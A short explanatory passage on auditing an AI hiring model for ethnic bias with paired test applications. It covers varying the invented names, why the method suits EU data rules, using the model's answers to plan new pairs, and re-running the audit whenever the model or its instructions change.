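Names are also imperfect cues, because they can suggest social class or age as well as ethnicity. It helps to use many names for each group and check that the result doesn't depend on a few of them. The auditor invents the cues, so the paired test may not require data on real applicants' ethnicity. This is an advantage in the European Union over comparing real outcomes by ethnic group, which does require that data.

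The model's own answers can still help the auditor plan. If the model mentions career breaks or a particular college when asked "could you be wrong?", she can add pairs that differ in that detail. She should also repeat the audit whenever the company changes the model or its instructions, because adding one sentence about selecting the top 10% brought back a gap in the hiring study.
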